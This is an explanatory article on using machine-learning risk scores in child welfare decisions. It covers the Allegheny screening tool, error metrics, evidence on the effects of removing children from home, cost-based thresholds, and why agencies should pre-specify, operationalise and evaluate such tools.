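# Why machine-learning tools for child welfare decisions must be pre-specified, operationalised and evaluated

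## Which child welfare decisions do risk scores inform?

Child welfare agencies are public bodies that respond when someone suspects a parent or carer of abusing or neglecting a child. In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for this work, with federal funding and under federal rules. Agency staff decide whether to investigate a family, whether to ask a court to place a child in foster care, and when a child in care can go home. Since 2016, some agencies have given staff risk scores to help with these decisions. A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks children by their predicted chance of a specified event, such as a court removing them from home within two years. Many newer models use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases.

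An inaccurate risk score can contribute to breaking up a family or leaving a child in danger. In *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) argued that because errors can do such serious harm, agencies must decide in advance what a tool is for, define its terms in data, and test it. How much work this takes depends on which of several decisions the tool informs.

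### From the hotline to a permanent home

A case starts with a referral, a report to the agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Anyone can call the hotline at any hour. In 2023, 71% of the reports that agencies acted on came from people who meet children through their work, such as teachers, police officers and medical staff, according to the US Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026) reports that agencies screened allegations about 7.7 million children in the year to September 2024.

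Hotline or intake staff decide whether to investigate a referral (screen it in) or not (screen it out). In some states a low-risk family gets an "alternative response" instead of an investigation, in which a caseworker assesses what the family needs and makes no finding about maltreatment. Federal statistics count these families as screened in. Staff screen out a referral when it does not concern abuse or neglect, when it contains too little information to act on, or when another agency should handle it. They decide quickly, using only the caller's account and the agency's records, which may hold almost nothing about a family new to the agency. According to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a Child Welfare Monitor blog post on the federal data, agencies screened in 47% of referrals in 2024, down from 58% in 2017. The post attributes much of the fall to changes in state policy and practice.

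A caseworker from child protective services, the agency's investigating arm, then visits the family. State rules often require a response within 24 hours in urgent cases and within several days in others. The Children's Bureau found that the median of average response times across 44 states was 69 hours in 2023. The caseworker speaks with the parents, people such as teachers and doctors, and often the child, sometimes alone.

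At the end of an investigation, the caseworker decides whether to substantiate the allegation, which means finding that abuse or neglect occurred as state law defines it. Child Welfare Monitor reports that 15.8% of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in 2024 had such a finding. An unsubstantiated allegation may be untrue, true but impossible to prove, or true but outside the legal definition. In Wisconsin, caseworkers decide separately whether someone maltreated the child and whether the child is safe, and the maltreatment finding does not determine whether the family gets services, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Initial Assessment*, a guide for families.

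A court decides whether to remove a child from home. Chor and colleagues place this decision after substantiation, but agencies sometimes move a child whom they believe to be in immediate danger while the investigation is still going on (Children's Bureau, *How the Child Welfare System Works*, 2020). An agency that does this without first asking a judge must appear in court on the next day the court is open, according to a guide from the Center for Court Innovation (2022), though the rules vary by state. The most serious decision in the sequence can therefore be made quickly and on very little evidence. About 175,000 children entered foster care in the year to September 2025. Neglect was a factor in 55% of those entries and physical abuse in 13%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

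The agency chooses where the child will live, usually with relatives or a foster family and less often in group care. From this point it knows the child far better and has more time to make decisions. Federal law requires a court hearing on the plan for a permanent home within 12 months of the child entering care, and every 12 months after that. For most children the plan is to return to their parents. But once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in care, the state must, with some exceptions, ask a court to end the parents' legal rights, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. Of the children who left care in the year to September 2025, 52% went back to their parents or informally to a relative, and 36% left through adoption or legal guardianship. Another 9% "aged out", meaning they became too old for foster care without having a permanent family.

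Researchers and agencies have built models for many of these steps. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 publications, of which 28 dealt with the risk of future maltreatment, 15 recommended a type of placement, five looked for what successful placements have in common, and two matched children with foster parents. Only 27 of the 50 described a working system, and the rest were proposals. For decisions late in the sequence, Chor and colleagues mention a Wisconsin model that identifies children likely to re-enter the system.

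They also point out that agencies make their most important decisions at the hotline and during the investigation, when they have the least data. The richer records that build up in foster care come too late to undo those decisions. A screening model therefore has the least data at the stage where it could help most.

In England, local councils are responsible for this work under the Children Act 1989, and a social worker decides within one working day how to respond to a referral. The Act has one track for children who need help and another, the section 47 enquiry, for cases where the council has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm. If the enquiry confirms the concern, a conference of professionals and family members considers whether the child needs a protection plan, so England has no exact counterpart to the American caseworker's substantiation. To remove a child in an emergency,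 social workers must first get a court order or turn to the police, who can hold a child in a safe place for up to 72 hours. Parents can also agree to let the council look after a child without a court order.

### Punitive and assistive

Chor and colleagues describe child welfare decisions as high-stakes because they directly affect children and families. A decision may be punitive, depriving a child of growing up in the birth family and parents of the chance to correct their own behaviour. It may also be assistive, protecting the child's safety and chance to thrive away from a harmful home. They write that prediction tools of any kind will influence staff to open an investigation or to extend a stay in foster care. Because these decisions are so serious, they argue, a tool's errors, risks, benefits and consequences are "especially costly, and therefore must be pre-specified, operationalized,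 and evaluated".

Pre-specification means writing down the decision, the population, the outcome, the measure of success and the rule for stopping before anyone sees results. Operationalisation means turning an aim such as "child safety" into exact definitions that a computer can apply to records. Evaluation means testing the predictions on new cases and testing how the tool affects decisions and children. Chor and colleagues go on to build a seven-step framework around these ideas, but in the passage itself they don't quantify how "costly" errors are or explain why that cost means the tools must be "pre-specified".

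A decision can be both punitive and assistive. In an investigation, a caseworker visits the home, questions the parents, and may interview the child alone and ask the school and the doctor about the family. This takes privacy from the parents and the child, even if the caseworker finds nothing. The same visit may also reveal that a child is in danger, or lead to help that the family wants. Of the children who received services after an investigation or other response in 2024, an estimated 84% received them while living at home, according to the Congressional Research Service. It therefore makes sense to call a decision "punitive" insofar as it takes something from a family, such as privacy, custody or time together, and "assistive" insofar as it gives protection or help.

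Chor and colleagues let the choice of a fairness measure depend partly on whether an intervention is punitive or assistive. An investigation can be seen as either. The main concern is investigating the wrong family if it is seen as punitive, and missing a child who needed it if it is seen as assistive. An agency therefore has to reconcile two answers about which fairness measure to use for investigations.

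The other example, extending a stay in foster care, means keeping a child in care longer instead of returning the child home or placing the child with another permanent family. This differs from the usual US meaning of "extended foster care", which is programmes that let young people remain in care past 18, in some states until 21. A longer stay too can protect a child from a dangerous home. But it also keeps the family apart for months longer, and because of the 15-month rule it can bring the parents closer to losing their parental rights.

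### How one score works

The best-documented example of a screening score is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016. Before then the county's screeners relied on their own judgement. They could look up a family in the county's Data Warehouse, a set of linked records from many public services, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. Nor did they learn afterwards how a family had fared, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, point out in a study of the tool's effect on racial gaps. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) adds that screeners used to screen in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screen out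 one in four of the highest-risk ones. (The figures presumably take the model's own ranking as the standard of risk, so they show inconsistency with the model more surely than they show error.)

The AFST score informs decisions about only some referrals. Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse. Counties have discretion over other referrals, which mainly concern neglect. These general protective services (GPS) referrals made up 85% of the 93,650 referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. Inadequate physical care appeared in 29% of them, a caregiver's substance abuse in 22% and physical maltreatment in 9%. National statistics exclude Pennsylvania's GPS cases, according to Child Welfare Monitor, so national rates are a poor guide to the families scored with the AFST.

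The developers built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made from 2010 to 2014, each with some 800 pieces of information that the county held when the referral came in. They looked for what distinguished the children who later had a certain event on record, which is called the model's label. The first version had two labels, a new referral and a removal from home. The county dropped new referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, and the model now predicts only whether a court will order the child's removal within two years. It uses earlier referrals, court and jail records, records from other county services and the child's birth record, and it covers everyone named in the referral, including parents and alleged perpetrators. It does not use race as a predictor. In late 2018 the county moved to LASSO, a form of regression that drops many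 candidate predictors by giving them a weight of zero.

The screener reads the allegations and the family's history, then runs the tool. It scores each child in the home from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest risk) and displays only the highest score, except at the two ends of the scale, where the screener sees a notice instead of a number. Under the rules of April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 in the household brings up a "high-risk protocol" notice, and the software sets the default decision to "screen in". A score of 1 to 12, if every child is at least seven, brings up a "low-risk protocol" notice and a default of "screen out". The county has changed these cut-offs over time. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier low-risk rule that covered scores below 11 in households with no child under 12.

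Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do. In the arrangement that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, screening out a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval but screening in a low-risk one does not, so the procedure favours investigation.

The investigators who visit the home never see the score, and they work in different offices from the screeners. The AFST therefore informs only the screening decision. It can still affect removals, because it changes which families get a visit. The county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so even a slight influence on each one adds up.

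The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the chance that a child will experience harm within two years. However, the model is trained to predict court-ordered removal, which differs from harm because a court may remove a child to prevent harm that has not happened, and children can suffer harm that never reaches a court.

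Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) use similar models, but such models remain the exception. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that about two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of forms on which workers answer fixed questions by hand.

### Counting the errors

A score becomes a recommendation when someone sets a threshold and the tool flags every child who scores above it. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives referrals about 1,000 children, 50 of whom would go on to suffer serious harm. The tool flags the 100 children with the highest scores, including 25 of those 50.

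| | Would suffer serious harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 (true positives) | 75 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 25 (false negatives) | 875 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a child the tool flags who would not have had the event. A false negative is a child the tool does not flag who does have the event. Precision is the share of flagged children who have the event, here 25 of 100, or 25%. Recall is the share of children with the event whom the tool flagged, here 25 of 50, or 50%.

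The false negative rate, which is one minus recall, is the share of children with the event whom the tool misses, here 25 of 50, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of children without the event whom the tool flags, here 75 of 950, or about 8%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 75%. Both figures are correct for the same tool, so an agency could cite the 8% to reassure the public and a critic could cite the 75% to alarm it.

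They are so far apart because serious harm is rare. If the agency picked 100 children at random, it would expect to find five of the 50, so the tool does five times better than chance but is still wrong about three in four of the children it flags. Accuracy, the share of all children whom the tool classes correctly, is no help here, because the tool scores 90% and flagging nobody would score 95%.

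Moving the line reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the agency flags the top 200 rather than the top 100, and the second hundred contains ten more of the children who would suffer harm. Recall rises from 50% to 70% and precision falls from 25% to 17.5%. The right place for the line depends on what the agency can do for the children above it. Chor and colleagues suggest that an agency with room for 100 children in a programme should judge a model by its precision among the top 100. They warn that the best model for choosing 100 children may not be the best for choosing 500.

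One common measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a model ranks a random child who has the event above a random child who does not. It does not depend on where the line is drawn. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the tool reports only whether a child is flagged, we can calculate a rough AUC from the table by counting ties as half. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs. In 25 × 875 = 21,875 of them, the tool flags only the child who has the event. In another 23,750 it flags both children or neither, which adds 11,875. The total is 33,750 out of 47,500, an AUC of 0.71. If only 10 children in 1,000 faced serious harm and the two error rates stayed the same, the AUC would not change, but precision would drop from 25% to about 6%.

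## What does a prediction error cost?

Precision, recall and AUC don't account for how much harm each error causes. In the example above, the tool makes 75 false positives and 25 false negatives. Those numbers alone can't show whether an agency should use the tool, because that depends on what the agency does when the tool flags a child. A false positive could lead to a needless investigation that may be over in weeks, or to a needless removal that can last for years.

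### What each mistake does to a family

When an agency investigates a family unnecessarily, the parents and the child lose privacy and have good reason to be afraid. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, a study of how investigations affect children's health, describes an implicit threat of removal that can cause stress and make families distrust institutions. The agency also uses caseworker time that another child may have needed. Much of this harm probably fades after the case closes, because the family is still together, but a parent who now fears the agency may not ask for help later.

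*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a study of a screening tool in Colorado, reports that a family the agency wrongly screens out often never learns that anyone made a report. Nobody visits, and the abuse or neglect can continue, in some cases until the child dies. Using California records for 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculated that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had already appeared in a report that no one investigated. Not all of those earlier decisions were necessarily mistakes, since some of the children may have been safe at the time. A new report gives the agency another chance to investigate, but it can't undo any harm the child suffered in between.

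A child who is removed needlessly loses the family home and often a school and friends as well. The parents lose custody. More moves tend to follow. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) reports that the average American foster child changes homes at least once, and a quarter do so three times or more. A court can return the child but cannot restore the lost time, and an adoption is meant to be permanent. Removal is also expensive. *Before and after out-of-home placement* (Cavalca, Ejrnæs and Gørtz, 2026) reports that in Denmark in 2016 a year with a foster family cost the public about €68,000 and a year in an institution more than €150,000, compared with about €11,000 for a year of ordinary schooling.

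The opposite mistake leaves a child with dangerous parents. Doyle cites a federal count of 1,400 child deaths a year that officials attributed directly to abuse. Most children whom an agency fails to protect survive, but with injuries or after years of neglect.

The effect of removal on parents is less clear. *Intergenerational involvement in out-of-home care and death by suicide in Sweden* reports that mothers whose child went into care had about three times the suicide risk of mothers with no such history. The problems that led to the removal could explain the higher risk. A Swedish study with a stronger design, described below, found little evidence that removal harms parents' health.

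In decisions to extend foster care, a false positive is a child who could safely go home but stays in care. A false negative is a child who goes home too early and suffers further maltreatment. The agency can reverse a needless extension at the next review, but the extra months add up and count towards the 15-month rule on ending parents' rights.

### Evidence from chance assignment

To measure any of these harms, researchers need to know how a child would have fared under the other decision. Comparing children in care with children who stayed at home doesn't show this, because the children in care usually came from worse homes. No agency would remove children at random, but many assign cases to investigators by rotation, which is effectively random.

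Doyle used this in Illinois, where each new case normally went to the next investigator on a local team's list. Some investigators recommended removal more readily than others. Doyle measured how strict each one was from their other cases, and then compared children who happened to get a strict investigator with children who happened to get a lenient one. The effect of removal is the difference in how the two groups turned out, divided by the difference in how many of them entered care:

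effect of removal = difference in outcome ÷ difference in removal rate

Doyle (2008), in *Child Protection and Adult Crime*, applied this to 23,254 children from outside the Chicago area. An investigator at the 90th percentile of strictness removed 21% of children, and one at the 10th removed 14%. Of the children who got the stricter investigator, 28% had an adult arrest between 2000 and 2005, against 25% of the others. That is three extra arrests for every seven extra removals, which implies that removal raised a child's chance of arrest by about 43 percentage points. Doyle's fuller calculation gave 39 points, and another statistical method gave 22. On those estimates, removal would make an arrest two to three times as likely. Doyle urged caution about the result, which rests entirely on a gap of three percentage points in arrests.

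The 2007 study had found much the same for teenagers. It covered children on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, most of them between 5 and 15 when an investigator first visited. Among 15,039 children in Chicago's county, removal raised the chance of appearing in juvenile court by 35 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 62. Among 20,091 girls across the state, it raised the chance of a teenage birth by 29 points, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Doyle concluded only that large benefits from foster care looked unlikely for these children.

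*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) used the same design in Michigan and found the opposite. It covered 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. Of the comparable children who stayed at home, 25.5% later appeared as alleged victims in a new investigation, and removal reduced this by 13.2 points, or about half. Confirmed maltreatment fell by a similar proportion. Removed children also attended about ten more days of school a year, and their maths scores rose by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a large but uncertain effect. A second Michigan study, *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022), found that removal substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions, whereas Doyle had found an increase.

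The Michigan gains first appeared three to five years after removal, when most of the children were back with their parents. Gross and Baron infer that the parents had changed, because removal in Michigan brings addiction treatment, parenting classes and a caseworker who checks on progress. They therefore estimate the combined effect of removal and these services.

Results from younger children are more mixed. In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2022) studied children whom Rhode Island's child welfare agency investigated before age six. Removal raised girls' test scores and reduced their chance of repeating a school year, but had no detectable effect on boys.

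*Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) used 26,579 observations from Swedish court files to compare children whose cases were assigned by rotation to stricter or more lenient judges. Among comparable children who stayed at home, 1.8% died by the year they turned 19, and removal raised that risk by 6.8 percentage points. Most of the extra deaths were suicides, and they happened while the children were still in care. Helénsdotter also read official investigations of the deaths and found that poor care, such as gaps in psychiatric treatment and a lack of supervision, had contributed to more than half of them. Harm from other young people in the same placement had contributed to a fifth.

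The size of that effect is doubtful. The sample included about 11,000 children and only about 80 deaths, and the 95% range runs from 1.5 to 13.4 points. Helénsdotter calculated that the study had about a 30% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. Significant estimates from studies with so little power tend to be too high. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the case reviews and a rise in psychiatric hospital admissions point in the same direction.

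### Why the results conflict

Foster care differs from place to place. Illinois children stayed in care longer than children in any other state at the time, about four years on average, and moved between foster homes more often than in all but two states. The Michigan children stayed for 19 months. Gross and Baron consider this a likely reason why their results differ from Doyle's, and they can statistically rule out harms in Michigan as large as those he found. They also suggest that practice improved across the country, partly because agencies placed more children with relatives. The explanation about relatives fits the Illinois figures poorly, because half of first placements there already went to relatives, while only 35% of Michigan's foster children were living with relatives in 2015.

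The children also differed. In the Swedish sample used to study deaths by age 19, the children were about 14 on average when the court ruled, and roughly four in ten cases concerned the child's own behaviour, such as drug use or crime. A placement that protects a neglected six-year-old may expose a troubled teenager to peers with more serious problems.

The method could also explain part of the disagreement. It works only if an investigator's strictness affects a child solely through removal. An investigator who also decides which services a family gets, or whether to call the police, breaks that condition. Helénsdotter's judges only approved or refused removal and barely met the family, so the Swedish design is less exposed to this problem. Gross and Baron also point out that some earlier studies, including a 2019 version of the Rhode Island study, followed only children with confirmed allegations.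 Investigators decide which allegations to confirm, so the children under strict and lenient investigators may not be comparable. When Gross and Baron restricted their own data in the same way, the benefits shrank a great deal.

All of these studies describe borderline cases. Suppose a strict investigator removes children above a moderate level of danger and a lenient one removes only those above a high level. Both would remove a child in extreme danger and leave a clearly safe child at home, so which investigator is assigned matters only for the children in between. In Illinois, Doyle found that these children were more often Black, female or aged 11 to 13 than the average investigated child, though the differences could be due to chance. The results don't show what would happen if agencies stopped removing the children in most danger.

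The evidence for a wider population is weaker. Cavalca and colleagues followed about 20,000 Danish children from two years before their first placement to two years after it, and compared them with children who entered care three years later. School absence fell by about 15 percentage points and criminal charges by about six. These estimates describe the average child in care, but they rest on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, and the groups were already diverging in schooling and hospital stays before placement.

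Only some borderline children are false positives. Others would have suffered serious harm at home, and the studies average over both groups. An agency can use that average to judge whether removing more borderline children would do good on balance, but not to work out how much harm one wrong removal does.

### Investigations and longer stays

There is little causal evidence on the effects of investigations. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* uses a cut-off in a screening system, above which the default is to investigate. Children just above the cut-off are almost identical to children just below it, so a sudden difference between them should come from the investigations. In the two months after the referral, the children just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. This supports the view that an investigation can protect a child, but two months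 is a short time and health records don't capture a parent's fear or a family's lost privacy, so the study barely measures the harm of a needless investigation.

The evidence on length of stay is even thinner. None of the studies above assigned longer or shorter stays by chance. The contrast between Illinois and Michigan suggests that long stays do harm, but the two systems differed in many other ways. The Swedish study partly compares shorter with longer stays, because in 80% of its cases the child was already in emergency care before the ruling. The judge was therefore often choosing between a return home after a few weeks and a longer stay. That choice is very different from an American court's decision about whether a child who has spent a year in care should stay for another six months.

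Doyle found that children removed by strict investigators stayed in care about as long as other removed children. If strict investigators removed more children who did not need it, and the system corrected such mistakes, the children they removed should have gone home sooner.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose an agency could agree on these costs. Let p be the probability that a child will suffer serious harm if the agency does nothing, C_FP the cost of acting on a child who would have been safe, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a child who is then harmed. If the agency acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it does not act, it is wrong with probability p. The expected costs are:

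acting: (1 − p) × C_FP

not acting: p × C_FN

Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the units can be arbitrary. If a missed harm costs 10 and a needless investigation costs 1, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, 25% of the 100 children the tool flags would suffer serious harm, which is well above the break-even probability. The tool's 75 false positives cost 75 and its 25 false negatives cost 250, for a total of 325. Flagging nobody would miss all 50 children who would suffer serious harm and cost 500, while investigating everyone would mean 950 needless investigations and cost 950.

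If a flag instead leads to removal, and a wrong removal costs 10, as much as a missed harm, the break-even probability rises to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The same model makes the same errors on the same children, but the false positives now cost 750. This brings the total to 1,000, twice the cost of flagging nobody.

| Whom the agency acts on | Cost if the action is investigation | Cost if the action is removal |
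|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 500 |
| The 100 highest scores | 325 | 1,000 |
| The 200 highest scores | 315 | 1,800 |
| Everyone | 950 | 9,500 |

The row for 200 children uses the earlier assumption that ten of the second hundred would suffer harm. That 10% risk is just above the break-even point for an investigation, so investigating these children lowers the total slightly. It is far below the break-even point for removal. A few of the top 100 children might have a risk above 50%, but a tool that reports only a flag can't identify them.

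Whether a tool is accurate enough depends on the action it triggers. A decision to extend foster care would need its own threshold, which would have to vary with the extension's length, because a needless extension harms a family more the longer it lasts.

The most doubtful of the rule's strong assumptions is that acting always prevents the harm. If an investigation prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes C_FP ÷ (C_FP + e × C_FN). With e at one half, the threshold for an investigation rises from 9% to about 17%. For the tool that flags 100 children, the benefit is 250 × e and the needless visits cost 75, so the tool beats doing nothing only if investigations prevent more than 30% of the harm among the children they reach.

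No one knows the true share. In the Colorado trial, hospital admissions for injuries fell when workers could see a score, even though the overall rate of investigation stayed the same, which suggests that well-targeted investigations prevent harm. However, Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, found that later confirmed maltreatment did not fall after agencies in 121 counties began using risk tools during investigations. Confirmed maltreatment is an imperfect measure of harm because it also depends on how closely an agency watches a family. Grimon and Mills distinguish between a child's level of risk and the benefit of a visit. A child at moderate risk may gain more from a first visit than a child at high risk whose family caseworkers have already visited many times without effect.

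The simple rule also assigns no cost to correct decisions. A removal that saves a child from serious abuse still separates that child from parents, siblings and school. If every removal cost 10, whether or not it was needed, and a missed harm also cost 10, removal wouldn't be justified at any probability below certainty. If foster care worked as well as it seems to have in Michigan, the cost might be far lower, and removal might even benefit some children apart from the danger it averts. An agency therefore can't take its costs from another state's research without asking whether its own foster care is more like Michigan's or more like that of Illinois in the 1990s.

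Finally, the rule requires p to be the chance of harm if the agency does nothing, but a model is trained on records from years in which the agency often intervened.

### Who may set the costs

The figures of 1 and 10 are invented, and no study could supply real ones. Research can estimate how many injuries an investigation prevents, but not how many needless investigations one prevented injury is worth.

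An agency that sets a risk threshold for investigation is judging how much worse a missed harm is than a needless investigation, even if it never states that judgement. For a threshold p, the implied ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p. An agency that investigates every child with a risk above 5% is treating a missed harm as 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, and one that uses a threshold of 20% is treating it as four times as bad. A developer who picks the threshold because it gives a manageable number of cases makes this judgement without anyone discussing it.

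Developers have no standing to decide the relative cost of errors, and agencies are not neutral either. The death of a child whom an agency had screened out can end careers, while a needless investigation rarely reaches the news. Managers deciding alone will probably set the cost of a false negative too high. They may also count the agency's spending as a cost, which could be defensible for investigations but would be hard to defend openly as a reason to leave a child in danger. Parents have an interest in setting the cost of a false negative low. Children are affected by both kinds of error but seldom have any say in the decision.

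Chor and colleagues sensibly want administrators, caseworkers, families and technical staff to help define the problem before anyone builds a model, but they do not say who decides when those groups disagree. Some of the weighing belongs to legislators, who have already done part of it. Pennsylvania requires every allegation of abuse to be investigated, so the threshold for those cases is zero. Swedish law allows removal against a family's wishes when conditions at home or the child's own destructive behaviour pose a palpable threat to the child's health or development. Neither law gives a ratio. An agency could reasonably propose one within these limits, publish it with its reasons, and let elected officials accept or reject it. A judge must still decide each removal on the evidence about that child, whatever ratio is agreed.

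A single ratio also doesn't show which families the errors affect. This matters in child welfare, where *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) traces unwarranted racial disparities through both screening and investigation.

### From high stakes to the three requirements

Chor and colleagues move directly from the harm errors cause to the demand that agencies pre-specify, operationalise and evaluate their tools. That demand is justified because errors in child welfare are at once harmful, often impossible to reverse, and poorly understood. Serious harm alone would not justify it, because an agency that knew how often a tool was wrong and what each error did could calculate the total harm, however large. If errors did little harm, an agency could use the tool and learn from its mistakes.

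The example shows why an agency must set the costs before it sees the results. If a needless investigation costs 1, the tool beats flagging nobody only if a missed harm costs more than 3. If a missed harm costs 2, the tool's total cost is 125, against 100 for flagging nobody, so the tool looks harmful. If a missed harm costs 4, the totals are 175 and 200, so the tool looks useful. Anyone who has already seen the error counts can pick a plausible cost that gives the result they want, unless the agency wrote down the action and the costs beforehand.

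Operationalisation matters because each cost is assigned to a particular event. The 10 in the example is the cost of serious harm. If the model's label is court-ordered removal, as in Allegheny County, a false negative is a child with a low score whom a court later removed. A child with a low score who suffered harm that never came before a court is a true negative, and the sum would count that child as a correct prediction.

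The other values in the formula have to come from evaluation: the tool's precision on new cases, the share of harm that an action prevents, and the action's effect on a child who did not need it. These values vary by agency and over time, and Illinois and Michigan show how much they can differ. The evaluation also has to compare the tool with the decisions staff already make. Every agency already flags some children, so beating the cost of 500 that comes from flagging nobody is weak evidence that the tool improves on current practice.

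Without such a test, nobody knows whether a tool is better than unaided screeners. Screeners have never passed one themselves, they also make harmful errors, and delaying a better tool prolongs those errors. These are fair reasons not to demand perfection, but they don't justify skipping the test. Scale is another reason for care, because a badly chosen label or threshold affects every family the agency scores until someone notices, while one screener's bad habit affects only the referrals that screener handles.

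## What should be fixed before a model is built?

An agency that has already seen its test results can adjust the measure of success as easily as the weight it gives each kind of error. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics deal with this problem through preregistration, which means writing down their question, measures and analysis before they see any results and lodging the plan with a third party that dates it. Pre-specifying a child welfare tool follows the same principle, but the agency must choose a decision and an action as well as an analysis.

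### Seven steps

Chor and colleagues divide the work into three phases. In the first, the agency picks the decision it wants to improve (step one) and checks what data it holds when staff make that decision (step two). In the second, developers build the model. They define what each row of data represents, which event the model will predict and what it will output (step three). They then choose predictors, data for training and checking, measures of success and types of model (step four), and compare the results (step five). In the third, the agency runs a field trial and deploys the model (step six), then monitors and retrains it (step seven).

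Most of what the agency must settle early belongs to step one, where it has to name the decision, the staff who make it and the event that prompts it. A goal such as helping caseworkers "do a better job" is too vague to test. The timing of the prediction determines which children and records belong in the data. In one of Chor and colleagues' examples, caseworkers get a prediction 20 days after a child's removal, to help them plan a placement within 30 days. The tool therefore covers children who have been away from home for 20 days, and developers may use only what the agency knew by then. The data would exclude a child who went home on day 12 and an assessment made on day 25.

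The agency also has to say what it will do for the children the tool flags, and for how many. In Chor and colleagues' example, the programme has 100 places and supports foster placements at risk of breaking down. Each month the tool lists the 100 children in foster homes who are most likely to have to move within six months. The programme's size sets the length of the list before anyone sees how well a longer or shorter list would perform.

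Developers also need a baseline that the model should outperform. Chor and colleagues suggest a simple rule, such as ranking children by one or two predictors. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), non-statutory advice for English councils, recommends recording how staff make the decision now and how children fare. Councils should do this at the design stage, because once staff start using a tool, nobody can observe how they would have decided without it.

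Chor and colleagues consider the children and families affected by the decision the most important people to consult. Parents, for example, should be able to ask when a score could be used against them. Early consultation can change the model's purpose. A foster carer might point out that a tool judged only on preventing moves could discourage staff from taking a child out of a harmful foster home. If the agency hears this after the model is finished, it may have to start again.

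### What developers may search

Chor and colleagues advise developers to try many types of model and many settings, with a broad range of predictors, because nobody can tell in advance which type will work best on a particular agency's records. Running hundreds of versions over several periods produces thousands of results.

Some of those results will be good by luck. Suppose developers build 1,000 models exactly as good as the earlier tool, which flags 100 children, 25 of whom would suffer serious harm. Each model's measured precision would vary around 25% with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. If the 1,000 results varied independently, the best would typically be more than three standard deviations above the average, at close to 40%. An agency that chose that model would expect 40% precision and get 25%. Real models are tested on the same children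 and share many predictors, so their chance errors are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but does not eliminate it.

The usual remedy is to divide the data into three sets. Developers fit the models on a training set and compare them on a validation set. They then test the best one once, on a test set they did not use to choose it. If they adjust the model after a disappointing result and test it again on the same children, the new figure is no longer a fair estimate of its performance.

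A separate test set does not protect against developers changing the question after seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, but one that used the same data to predict the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten re-posts, so "no" is nearly always the right answer. Serious harm to children is also rare, so developers who choose the measure afterwards could make a weak model look strong in the same way.

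Hofman and colleagues propose two forms. Researchers complete form A before they train any model, recording the question, the event, the predictors, how they will construct the training and test data, the measure with any cut-off, and the baseline. Before completing it, they may check the data for gaps and errors, but they may not look at how the predictors relate to the outcome. They complete form B once the model is final but before they test it, recording how they built the model, whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and what has changed since form A.

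Developers do not have to specify the type of model in Form A. They can try any number of model types, settings, predictors and ways of summarising a family's history, provided they use only the training and validation data. An untouched test set will still give a fair estimate of the chosen model's performance. Before the search, the agency fixes the decision, the children covered, the event and its time window, the number of children flagged, the performance measure, the minimum performance, the baseline and the test data. The plan should also include some limits on predictors. For example, an agency that has promised parents not to use their health records should exclude those records before anyone learns how much they would improve the model.

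Chor and colleagues would leave one important choice until after the models are built, because they think it is hard to agree in advance how much accuracy to give up for fairness, or for a model that caseworkers can understand. They would show the people concerned a range of finished models and let them choose. People probably judge such trade-offs better with real examples in front of them. But this choice also relies on validation results, so the agency should set a minimum for each criterion beforehand and confirm the chosen model on the test set.

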